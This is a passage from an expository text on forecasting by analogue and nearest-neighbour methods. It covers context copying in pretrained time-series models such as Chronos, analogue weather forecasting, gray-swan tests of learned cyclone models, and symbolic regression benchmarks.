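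However, this failure is visible in Mason and colleagues' charts, where the present appears in an empty region of the plot, farther than usual from its neighbours. An equation alone gives no such warning. The official then knows not to trust the forecast, but still lacks a better one. Getting one would require a model of how the new disease spreads, and such models are not reliably better either. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 statistical and mechanistic models on simulated epidemics, and each was the most accurate at some point and the least accurate at another.

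## Pretrained forecasting models that copy from recent data

A fishery forecaster searches the fishery's own records for similar moments. Amazon, Google and others now offer general forecasting models trained once on hundreds of billions of data points from many sources. A user gives the model a stretch of recent data, called the context, and the model continues it without retraining.

Pretrained forecasting models are large neural networks, but some may work in a simple way. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) report in *Context Parroting* that Amazon's Chronos often finds the part of its context most like the latest values and copies what came next. When it does this, it is an instance-based predictor whose stored examples are the context. Zhang and Gilpin wrote this strategy as a short algorithm, which predicted chaotic systems better than the pretrained models did.

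### The copying algorithm

The user first chooses D, the number of recent values to match. The program then follows these steps:

1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Calculate the Euclidean distance from them to every earlier run of D consecutive values, leaving out the most recent runs.
3. Pick the run with the smallest distance.
4. Copy everything that followed it, up to the end of the context.
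5. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied stretch.

The eleven counts from the logistic map, used earlier to illustrate fish forecasting, can serve again:

0.400, 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293, 0.766, 0.664, 0.826, 0.532

With D = 2, the program looks for the earlier pair closest to 0.826 and 0.532. It finds 0.861 and 0.444 and copies the six values that followed.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
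|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied forecast | 0.913 | 0.293 | 0.766 | 0.664 | 0.826 | 0.532 |
| True value | 0.921 | 0.269 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.721 | 0.744 |

The first three values are within 0.04 of the truth, but the sixth is off by 0.21. The forecast then starts again at 0.913.

The copying algorithm is k-NN with k = 1, applied to a delay embedding. It picks one neighbour and follows it to the end of the record, whereas simplex projection averages several neighbours and can choose new ones at each step.

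### A test on 135 chaotic systems

Zhang and Gilpin tested the algorithm on 135 simulated chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. They measured time in Lyapunov times because errors grow faster in some systems than in others. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). They chose 20 random starting points for each system, gave every method 512 points of context and had it predict the next 300, which covered ten Lyapunov times.

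The largest model tested was Google's TimesFM-2.0, with 500 million parameters. Chronos, its successor Chronos-Bolt and Time-MoE have about 200 million each. Copying had the lowest error and came closest to the long-run distribution of the system's states. The table gives results for five of the methods, with every series scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time | Lyapunov times before the forecast failed |
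|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.23 | 2.15 |
| Chronos | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Time-MoE | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The paper's main error measure favours copying. It divides each error by the sum of the sizes of the true and predicted values. The researchers shifted every series to have a mean of zero, so a forecast of the mean gets the worst possible score whatever the true value is. The absolute errors in the table don't have this problem, and squared errors rank the methods in the same order, so copying's lead isn't due to the choice of measure.

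Copying also did well on data from outside this collection. When forecasting fifty steps ahead, it had an average error of 0.62 on heart recordings, compared with 0.68 for the next best model, Moirai-2.0. On electronic circuits, its average error was 0.083, compared with 0.111 for Chronos. Moirai-2.0 and Time-MoE did slightly better than copying on a simulated turbulent flow. Copying needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did.

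### Why other models drift to the mean

TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt shared a different failure. They underestimated the swings of the system, and their forecasts often settled quickly near the mean.

The way developers train these models helps to explain this. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A forecast of c has an expected squared error of

½c² + ½(1 − c)²

which is smallest at c = ½, a value that never occurs. Training on squared error, as with TimesFM, therefore rewards forecasts of the average. Chronos instead divides the range of values into bins and learns a probability for each one. It can give 0 and 1 equal probability and then commit to one of them. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, tried the models on a series that jumped at random between 0 and 1. TimesFM's forecasts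 moved towards the middle, while those of Chronos stayed near 0 or 1.

The bins also encourage copying. They made it hard for the transformer trained on orbits to learn which positions were close together. In Chronos, they make similar values look more distinct, and Yu and colleagues found that the network attends almost entirely to the most relevant part of the context. Chronos-Bolt, which takes ordinary numbers as input, spreads its attention more widely. This makes it worse at copying but can help on tasks that require combining information from across the context.

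A forecast that drifts to the mean is reasonable if the user wants the smallest squared error, as in the long-range fish forecasts, but useless to someone who wants to know how high the peaks will be.

### Induction heads

Language models also copy from their context, and researchers have identified circuits that do it. In a transformer, many units called heads carry out the attention step. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes B more probable as the next token.

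It relies on another head in an earlier layer. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the process for the sequence "a b c a b":

1. The earlier head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "c" now has a record of "b".
2. At the final "b", the induction head looks for a position with a record of "b". It finds "c" and copies it as the prediction.

To detect induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the repeat only from the first copy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), experiments that disabled induction heads in small transformers showed that these heads help the model learn from its context. The mechanism in larger models is more complex.

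Copying a time series requires the network to match several values at once and to accept approximate matches. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads could do this together, which would help explain why language models trained on text can forecast numbers without retraining. Their suggestion was speculative, but Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from forecasting models. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, they identified specific heads responsible for copying from the context. They also found that every model they studied could lose entire layers and still work well.

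### Context length and the attractor's dimension

A longer context gives the algorithm more stretches to choose from, so the best match is usually closer. How much closer depends on the system's attractor, the set of states it keeps returning to.

Suppose the context contains L states spread over an attractor with d dimensions. The number of them within a small distance r of the present state is roughly c × L × r^d, where c is a constant. The nearest one lies at about the distance where this number reaches 1:

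c × L × r^d = 1, so r = (cL)^(−1/d)

The distance to the nearest look-alike shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the context length and d is the dimension of the attractor. Zhang and Gilpin found that the error one step ahead is proportional to this distance on average, so it shrinks at the same rate. Halving the error takes four times as much context for a two-dimensional attractor and 32 times as much for a five-dimensional one.

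This is the curse of dimensionality again, but d is the dimension of the attractor, not the number of variables. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, has three variables, but its attractor has a dimension of about 2.06. Attractors of chaotic systems usually have fractional dimensions. Across the simulated systems, the measured rate of improvement and 1/d had a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would mean that they put the systems in the same order.

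Longer forecasts gain less from more data. The initial mismatch grows by a factor of e in each Lyapunov time, so halving it keeps the forecast accurate for only another 0.69 (ln 2) Lyapunov times. On a two-dimensional attractor, halving the mismatch requires four times as much data.

In 2024 Toni Liu and colleagues reported that language models' forecasts of dynamical systems improve with context length according to a similar power law. They wrote in their paper's title that the models "learn governing principles". But a program that only copies produces the same kind of improvement, as Zhang and Gilpin's derivation shows, so the power law is not evidence that a model has found the governing equations. The derivation doesn't prove that the language models were copying.

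### A description of the predictor, not of the system

When Chronos copies from recent data, a few lines of code describe what its 200 million parameters are doing, and the user can inspect the matching stretch of data. This is an unusually complete explanation for a neural network of this size.

However, the same explanation applies to a heartbeat, an electronic circuit and the Lorenz system. A doctor couldn't use it to learn why a patient's heart rate rose or how a drug would affect it. A researcher could estimate the dimension of the system's attractor by running the algorithm with different context lengths and measuring how quickly the forecasts improve. But the dimension is a single number, and systems with quite different equations can share it.

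Zhang and Gilpin write that a model that cannot beat copying "arguably has failed to learn the underlying physics". But a model can also beat copying without learning any physics. Chronos beat copying when the context was short, and the researchers suggest that it did this by continuing local trends. They recommend testing models on tasks that copying cannot solve, such as inferring an unmeasured quantity or predicting behaviour under conditions absent from the context.

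### DynaMix and the limits of copying

A copied forecast eventually repeats itself, unlike a chaotic system, which never does. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, designed a model called DynaMix to reproduce such long-run behaviour. They trained the model, which has only about 10,000 parameters, on 34 simulated systems. To check its forecasts of the Lorenz system, they measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow. The true value was 0.87. DynaMix's forecasts gave 0.96 and those of Chronos gave 0.02, close to the zero expected of a repeating cycle.

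In Zhang and Gilpin's test, copying predicted better than DynaMix. On forecasts of about 9,500 steps, copying better reproduced differences between the systems' fractal dimensions (a correlation of 0.72 with the true values, against 0.52), but DynaMix did better on their Lyapunov exponents (0.47 against 0.34).

DynaMix does not simply copy, but it may not be far from doing so. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified it in stages, checking that it still performed well, until they had a nearest-neighbour rule with two adjustable numbers. A version with only one, α, is

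next state = (state that followed the nearest stored one) + α × (present state − nearest stored state)

Suppose the present state is 2.1 and the nearest stored state is 2.0, which was followed by 2.5. With α = 0, the rule predicts 2.5, which is pure copying. With α = 1, it keeps the gap of 0.1 and predicts 2.6. If α is slightly above 1, the gap widens at each step until a different stored state becomes the nearest. The researchers proved that pure copying always ends in a cycle, while values of α above 1 can produce chaos.

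With α fixed in advance at 1.006, the rule performed about as well as models trained separately on each system. This doesn't prove that DynaMix works the same way internally, although its part that compares the present with the context was already close to picking a single nearest neighbour. The experiments also suggest why ordinary training leads to copying. α came out below 1 when the researchers fitted the rule to predict one step ahead, but was typically about 1.01 when they fitted it to long-run behaviour.

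Some transformers use more of the context than a single matching episode. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained small transformers on one chaotic system and tested them on another. The forecasts implied that the networks used delay embedding and estimated, from the whole context, how likely the system was to move from one group of similar states to another. This method still relies on counting what happened in the context, and it doesn't give the user an equation.

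### Trends and newer models

Like other neighbour methods, copying cannot continue a trend. Given the numbers from 1 to 10 and D = 2, the algorithm matches 9 and 10 with 7 and 8, the closest pair it may use, and forecasts 9, 10, 9, 10. Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge this limitation and note that newer pretrained models can handle simple drift. DynaMix also has difficulty when a system's statistics change over time or it passes a tipping point into a new kind of behaviour.

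In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how nine pretrained models respond to trends and other patterns. They generated pairs of series that differed in only one property, such as the slope of a trend, and measured whether the forecasts differed as they should. A score of 1 means a response of the right size, 0 means no response, and a negative score means a response in the wrong direction. For slope, Google's TimesFM 3 scored 1.01 and Amazon's Chronos-2 scored 0.91, but three other models scored between −0.45 and −0.82. The median score across seven types of pattern was 0.46.

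The researchers also used linear probes to look for the slope inside each network. They could read it almost perfectly in eight of the nine models, including the three whose forecasts responded to it in the wrong direction. The exception was TimesFM 3, whose forecasts responded to slope most accurately.

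## Weather forecasting: past maps, physical equations and learned models

Physicists have known the equations that govern the atmosphere since the nineteenth century, whereas nobody knows the correct equation for a fish population. The atmospheric equations are Newton's laws of motion applied to air, plus laws for heat, moisture and the conservation of mass. Forecasters can solve these equations, search for similar weather in the past, or train neural networks on past weather without giving them the equations.

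### Looking for the same map twice

Analogue forecasting applies to weather the same look-alike method that ecologists use for fish. The forecaster searches an archive for the past weather map most like today's and predicts that the weather will develop as it did then. Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered forecasting by equations, doubted in 1922 that this could work. He pointed out that astronomers don't predict the planets' positions by finding an earlier date with the same arrangement, because the same arrangement never recurs.

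The meteorologist Edward Lorenz tested the idea in 1969 by comparing maps from similar dates in different years, using five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere at three levels of the atmosphere. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". He could still measure how quickly such forecasts go wrong, because the difference between two similar maps behaves like a measurement error in one of them. The smallest differences he found doubled in about eight days, and he estimated that much smaller ones would double in about two and a half. At the faster rate, the error in even a very close match would grow about sevenfold in a week.

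In a later case, the closest past matches were mediocre and gave forecasters only limited help. In September 2014 it was unclear whether an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, would develop. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014) describes a search for the years since 1950 whose sea temperatures had followed the most similar course over 13 months, with more weight on recent months. An El Niño followed in three of the six closest years but not in the other three. Their temperatures the next January ranged from 0.3 degrees below normal to 1.4 above. That range was narrower than six random years would have given, but wider than that of the best equation-based and statistical models. Anyone could look up the six years and check the comparison, but it was still unclear whether an El Niño would develop.

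### An archive of 10³⁰ years

In 1994 Huug van den Dool calculated how long a weather archive would have to be to contain a match for a given wind and pressure pattern over the whole Northern Hemisphere, to within measurement error. It would have to span about 10³⁰ years, while the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

A simplified calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose N independent features describe a weather map, and each matches today's value on one past day in ten. The chance that all N match on a given day is (1/10)^N, so the forecaster needs about 10^N past days to find one match. Only about 60 days a year fall within a month of today's date, so the archive has to cover about 10^N / 60 years.

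| Independent features | Past days needed | Length of archive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 years |
| 4 | 10,000 | 170 years |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 170 million years |
| 32 | 10³² | 1.7 × 10³⁰ years |

Each extra feature multiplies the wait by ten. The true waits would be longer, because consecutive days have similar weather and each adds less than one independent example. More precise instruments don't shorten the wait. If the forecaster halves the permitted difference in every feature, the wait is multiplied by about 2^N, or about 4 billion for 32 features.

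*The prediction of future from the past* reaches the same result through Kac's lemma, a theorem about how often a system returns to a given set of states. The average time between returns is one divided by the share of time the system spends in that set. The theorem also covers systems that aren't chaotic, so the number of features, more than chaos, makes a match hard to find. Chaos limits how long the match remains useful.

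Matching maps is feasible for small regions because they have fewer independent features. In 1989 van den Dool matched maps only within a circle of about 900 kilometres' radius, roughly 1 per cent of the hemisphere, and usually found several good analogues. When the analogues' forecasts disagreed, their average tended to be less accurate, so disagreement gave the forecaster some warning. But a weather system moving at 50 kilometres an hour crosses 900 kilometres in 18 hours. After that, the weather at the centre depends on air that was outside the circle, where the maps may have had nothing in common.

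Another solution is to build a match from several poor ones. NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* describes this method for seasonal forecasts of sea temperature. The program looks for weights such that

present pattern ≈ w₁ × (past pattern 1) + w₂ × (past pattern 2) + …

and applies the same weights to whatever followed each past pattern. The blend can come as close to the present as the user likes. However, it assumes that a mixture of patterns develops into the same mixture of outcomes, which is exactly true only for linear systems. The forecaster also can't point to a past season and say that it looked like this one, so the method gives up much of what made analogues easy to explain.

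### Stepping the equations forward

An equation-based forecast needs no precedent. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. The equations give the rate at which each quantity is changing, and the computer uses it to work out the values a few minutes later. In a much simplified form, the effect of wind on temperature is

new T = T − (u × Δt / Δx) × (T − T_upwind)

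where u is the wind speed, Δt the time step, Δx the width of a box and T_upwind the temperature of the box the wind is blowing from. Suppose a box is 28 kilometres wide and at 15 degrees, its upwind neighbour is at 13 degrees, and the wind blows at 10 metres a second. In ten minutes the air moves 6 kilometres, and the temperature falls by 6/28 of the two-degree difference, to 14.6 degrees. The computer makes similar calculations for every quantity in millions of boxes, then starts again from the new values.

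The equations can't directly represent anything smaller than a grid box, which often includes thunderstorms and turbulence, so modellers estimate their effects from the box averages using approximate formulas with adjustable constants. The starting values are also slightly wrong, and the errors grow. Forecasting centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

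A forecaster can inspect a model built on physical equations term by term. If it predicts a sudden drop in temperature, they can calculate how much of the drop came from wind, radiation and evaporation. They can also rerun the forecast with a cooler sea or without a mountain range. But they can't read tomorrow's weather directly off the equations the way they can read a planet's period off Kepler's law. The equations are short, but the forecast takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so a forecaster can understand each step without understanding the result as a whole.

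### Networks trained on past weather

Learned weather models are neural networks that take in the present state of the atmosphere and predict its state some hours later. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast. In 2023, Huawei's Pangu-Weather became one of the first to rival physics-based models. According to *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, it trained on 39 years of weather data and, in tests on 2018 weather, was more accurate than the leading European physics model and more than 10,000 times faster. Its typical five-day error in the height of a pressure surface about 5.5 kilometres up, a standard test, was 30 metres, against 34 for the European model.

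The estimate of 10³⁰ years applies to matching whole maps. A network can use the much shorter record of thirty-nine years because it can learn from thousands of examples, in different places and seasons, how one kind of pressure pattern develops. It can then handle combinations of patterns that have never occurred together.

These networks still depend on the physical equations, though. Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. Most learned models also start each forecast from an analysis made the same way. Physics had already shaped the data, as it had the planetary positions that NASA's service calculated from gravitational models.

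The strongest recent results are for tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes and typhoons). In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) present Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones model. They trained it on decades of global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 storms, which records storm strength more accurately than the global data. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its average error in predicting a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 335 for GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, and 370 for the European physics-based ensemble.

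A storm's strength had been harder for learned models. Three days ahead, the new model's error in wind speed was 3.75 knots (7 kilometres an hour) smaller than that of HAFS, an American physics model built for hurricanes. It also did better on rapid intensification, when winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. The researchers scored these forecasts as

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

The score rose from just under 0.3 for the leading operational models to 0.5. This is a large gain, but a score of 0.5 still means there are as many errors as hits.

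Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center now ranks the model among its best tools, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. In October 2026 the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted southeastern Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). This is only one storm, but the result is consistent with the averages over several seasons.

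Physics models still contribute to hurricane forecasts. The Hurricane Center averages several models into a consensus. When Alet and colleagues simulated adding their learned model to it, errors in storm position fell by an average of 28 per cent and errors in strength by 6 per cent. For strength at longer range, the existing consensus was more accurate than the learned model alone. The learned model and the physics models tend to err on different occasions, so averaging them cancels some of the errors.

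It is less clear what a person can learn about hurricanes from the model. Forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength required fine detail about its core, which is why HAFS uses a very fine grid. WeatherNext Cyclones uses data with a resolution of only 28 kilometres. Alet and colleagues conclude that coarse data contain more information about strength than anyone had recognised. This is a finding about the atmosphere, like the discovery that sea temperature improves salmon forecasts. But it doesn't identify the information, and Google DeepMind says it is still an open research question how the model does so well at this resolution.

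### Removing the strongest storms

An equation-based model can calculate a storm stronger than any on record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a learned model can do the same. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Since the record has no gray swans to test on, the researchers created artificial ones by deleting strong storms from the training data.

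They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that is relatively cheap to train, and prepared five versions of the weather from 1979 to 2015:

- **Full:** all the data.
- **No strong storms:** the data without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. Lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm.
- **Random:** a control set of the same size as the second, from which the team removed other moments at random and kept every strong storm.
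- **No Western Pacific** and **No North Atlantic:** the data without strong storms in that one ocean basin.

The researchers trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting points.

The forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 were typical. Nearly all those from networks trained on the full and random training sets reached Category 5 strength (below 970 hectopascals), though about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. When these networks were started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data.

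k-NN can never predict beyond its stored outcomes. Nothing in FourCastNet's design imposes such a limit, but its forecasts levelled off at nearly the same place. The networks also gave no sign that anything was wrong. They forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, which for someone deciding whether to evacuate is the most dangerous kind of error. An analogue forecaster would at least have seen that the nearest past storm was a poor match.

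The problem didn't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. The networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather and weak storms. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms just as accurately, since a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds.

### What transferred between oceans

Networks trained without the strong storms of just one basin did much better in that basin than networks trained without strong storms from anywhere. They predicted that all the tested storms would intensify, and many of their pressure forecasts fell well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, networks trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as those trained on everything. This transfer between basins was surprising because the inputs implicitly contain each storm's location, so the networks could have tied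 what they learned to particular places.

A network trained without the North Atlantic storms still had most of the examples, because that basin accounted for only 9 per cent of the strong storms. The Western Pacific accounted for about 51 per cent, so its storms would be harder to replace.

The data without strong tropical storms still contained winter storms from higher latitudes with pressures just as low, but these didn't help the network forecast strong tropical storms. Sun and colleagues explain that winter storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone runs on heat released by condensing water, and that the two kinds of storm have different relationships between wind and pressure. In the terms of a neighbour method, the network's similarity depended on the whole pattern, not on pressure alone.

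The experiment is unusually well controlled, since the random set rules out a shortage of data as the explanation. Its main limit is that it covers only one model and one kind of extreme. The researchers expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but didn't retrain any of them.

### Do learned models respond like the atmosphere?

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to disturb it and compare the response with known physics. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from weather averaged over a long period, which never occurs on any actual day, and made four kinds of local change.

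When they added a steady source of heat in the tropics, the winds around it formed the pattern that theory predicts, and large waves spread towards the poles. A small disturbance to the North Pacific jet stream grew into realistic storms with fronts. When they altered only the pressure field, the winds adjusted to it within about six hours. A weak low-pressure area over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was strong enough at the start, but not if they removed all the moisture from the air.

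These results are good reason to think that Pangu-Weather does more than recall past maps, because its training data contained nothing like the starting conditions. They don't conflict with the failure on gray swans, since the disturbances were unfamiliar but not extreme.

Sun and colleagues found a physical relation that FourCastNet did not obey. Above the lowest kilometre or so of a tropical cyclone, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the outward effects of the wind:

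g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + f × V

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, V the wind speed, r the distance from the centre and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second at 20 degrees north, 50 kilometres from the centre, the right-hand side is 0.0525 metres per second squared. The pressure surface must therefore rise by 5.4 metres for every kilometre away from the centre.

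The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts did not, even when it had trained on all the data and predicted the storm's strength fairly well. So a network can forecast a storm well with winds and pressures that are physically inconsistent with each other. Forcing the network to satisfy this balance might also not fix its failure on unseen storms, since the networks that succeeded violated it about as much.

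Learned models can also be too stable. In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig made very small changes to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow very fast at first, and this "butterfly effect" limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In Pangu-Weather they hardly grew, although larger differences, about the size of today's measurement errors, grew more or less correctly. The full title of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) leaves open whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug. It may do little harm to daily forecasts, because today's measurement errors are much larger than the differences that failed to grow. But using the model to find out how far ahead weather is predictable would give the wrong answer.

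### Replies and later tests

Alet and colleagues write that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extremes. They attribute the improvement to predicting a range of outcomes, so that training doesn't push the model towards a blurred average, and to a storm database that supplies many more examples of extreme winds. Both reasons are convincing for rare events but don't apply to unprecedented ones, because the database contains plenty of Category 5 storms. The model helped forecasters predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica in 2025, but Hurricane Patricia, off Mexico in 2015, was stronger. Nobody has yet repeated the deletion experiment on this model.

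*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026) tested three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two that run operationally had a bigger advantage over the European ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, the opposite of what critics would expect. Developers had trained these two on ERA5, then adjusted them on newer European analyses. The models learned the relation between wind and pressure in the newer data, but the range of storm strengths they produced stayed close to that of ERA5.

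The evidence on other extremes is less favourable for learned models. In 2026 Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that physics-based models outperformed learned ones on record-breaking weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of typhoons from 2020 to 2024 better than physics models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

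An event can also be unprecedented in one region but not in others. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a follow-up to their experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and others study the 2024 Dubai rainstorm, which was far outside the local record. They attribute successful forecasts of it to similar storms the network had seen in other parts of the world. This agrees with the transfer between ocean basins, and suggests that forecasters deciding whether to trust a learned model should search the whole globe for comparable events, which is a return to looking for analogues.

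One possible remedy is to add artificial storms to the training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model that lets a program calculate how each starting value affects the outcome. They made small changes to the conditions before Hurricane Fiona in 2022 so that the simulated storm curved west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and reached a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Four other hurricanes gave similar results. Because these storms never happened, there are no observations to check them against, and anyone who trains on them has to rely on the physical equations to judge whether they are possible.

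## Ordinary tables of data: what a readable equation costs in accuracy

Most tables of data have no theory behind them comparable to the physics that weather forecasters can use to check a learned model. One table might list crime rates in 47 American states, another the air pollution beside a road or the harvests of a vineyard. Nobody expects a law like Kepler's to connect the columns, so insisting on a readable equation may mean worse predictions. Researchers have tried to measure this loss of accuracy by running equation finders and other predictors on many tables.

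### SRBench

The first large comparison was SRBench, described in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues ran 14 equation finders and seven other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. On 122 "black-box" problems, they compared the methods on accuracy and model size. The other 130 problems came from known equations, mostly in physics, and tested whether a program could recover the exact formula.

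The seven rivals were linear regression, a neural network, four methods that combine many decision trees, and kernel ridge regression. Only kernel ridge regression keeps its training examples. It predicts

ŷ(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

where K measures how similar the query x is to a stored example. Weighted k-NN averages the stored outcomes, whereas kernel ridge regression fits all the coefficients α together and allows them to be negative. SRBench did not include k-NN itself.

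According to the summary in *SRBench++* (2024), equation finders that use genetic search tended to do best on the black-box problems. In Cava Lab's *Intelligible Predictive Models*, the group that runs the benchmark writes that on many tasks, equations are simpler than the leading black boxes and predict as well or better. Still, the most accurate programs typically wrote formulas with a few dozen to several hundred symbols. That is far smaller than a set of a thousand decision trees, but few people could follow a formula with several hundred symbols.

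The black-box problems also favoured equations more than the name suggests. Half of them were variations on the Friedman data sets, which a computer generates from a fixed formula plus noise, so those tables had an underlying formula to find.

For the problems with known formulas, the researchers added noise of up to 10 per cent to the outcomes. Without noise, AI Feynman, a program designed for physics equations, recovered about half of the formulas exactly, roughly twice as many as its nearest competitor. But it was very sensitive to noise and lost its lead as the noise rose.

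### The 2025 revision

On its project page, *SRBench*, Cava Lab asks researchers to use the 2025 edition instead of the 2021 results. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new edition, which covers 25 equation finders but only 24 data sets, 12 of them black-box tables and 12 from science. Friedman data make up at most a quarter of the black-box tables. Each program ran 30 times on each data set.

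No program did best on every table. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, which all use genetic search, had some of the highest overall scores. Most of the leaders fit the constants in a separate step, as PySR does. The scores are optimistic because they come from whichever of the 30 runs did best on the test data, and a user without the test outcomes cannot tell which run that is. The new edition compares equation finders only with one another, so it doesn't update the earlier comparison with black boxes.

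On the scientific data sets, the programs recovered only one accepted law. Even Kepler's third law, which PySR had found in all five of Cranmer's attempts, eluded them. On the accuracy-complexity front for the planets, the formula closest to the law was

T = 1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The formula's R² rounds to 1.00, but its predictions level off beyond Saturn. When they are converted back to years using the average and spread of the six planets' periods, they never exceed about 37 years, while Uranus takes 84 years to complete an orbit. A readable formula can therefore fail outside the range of its data in the same way as k-NN.

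A likely reason is that Aldeia and colleagues standardised every column, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In these units Kepler's law is no longer a × √a, with four nodes. It becomes approximately

T = 0.57 × (a + 0.93)^1.5 − 0.71

which has nine nodes and four constants to fit. The programs also trained on only three-quarters of each data set, which leaves four or five planets. Standardising is routine and harmless for many predictors, but here it hid the short formula that the search was supposed to find.

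### Current standings

Zhang, Wu and colleagues published a newer ranking in their paper *SymbolicArena* (September 2026). They collected 664 problems with known formulas, chose 50 that gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, and ran 15 programs on them for up to three hours each. The table shows four of the programs.

| Program | Accuracy within the training range | Accuracy outside it | Match with the true formula |
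|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | 78 | 73 | 42 |
| PySR | 70 | 66 | 45 |
| FePySR | 60 | 55 | 48 |
| LLM-SR | 43 | 33 | 36 |

On the accuracy scales, seven points correspond to a roughly tenfold difference in squared error. In the last column, a formula equivalent to the true one gets full credit and a similar one gets up to half. The share of formulas recovered exactly can't be higher than the score, so even FePySR, which adds a neural network to PySR, recovered at most 48 per cent exactly.

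The most accurate program, iMCTS, matched the true formulas less closely than PySR and FePySR did. Language models had shown the same gap between predicting well and finding the right formula. LLM-SR's low scores are weak evidence about current language models, because Zhang and colleagues ran it with a Llama model. They also used default settings for every program, and tuning could change the ranking.

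### Neighbours and equations on 216 tables

The benchmarks above test equation finders mainly on data that follow a known formula. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) removed artificial tables and compared readable methods on the rest, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. PySR represented symbolic regression, and k-NN was one of the eight other methods tested on the numerical tables. They tuned each method separately for each table, then gave it up to five minutes to train.

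For numerical outcomes, the methods fell into three groups by average rank:

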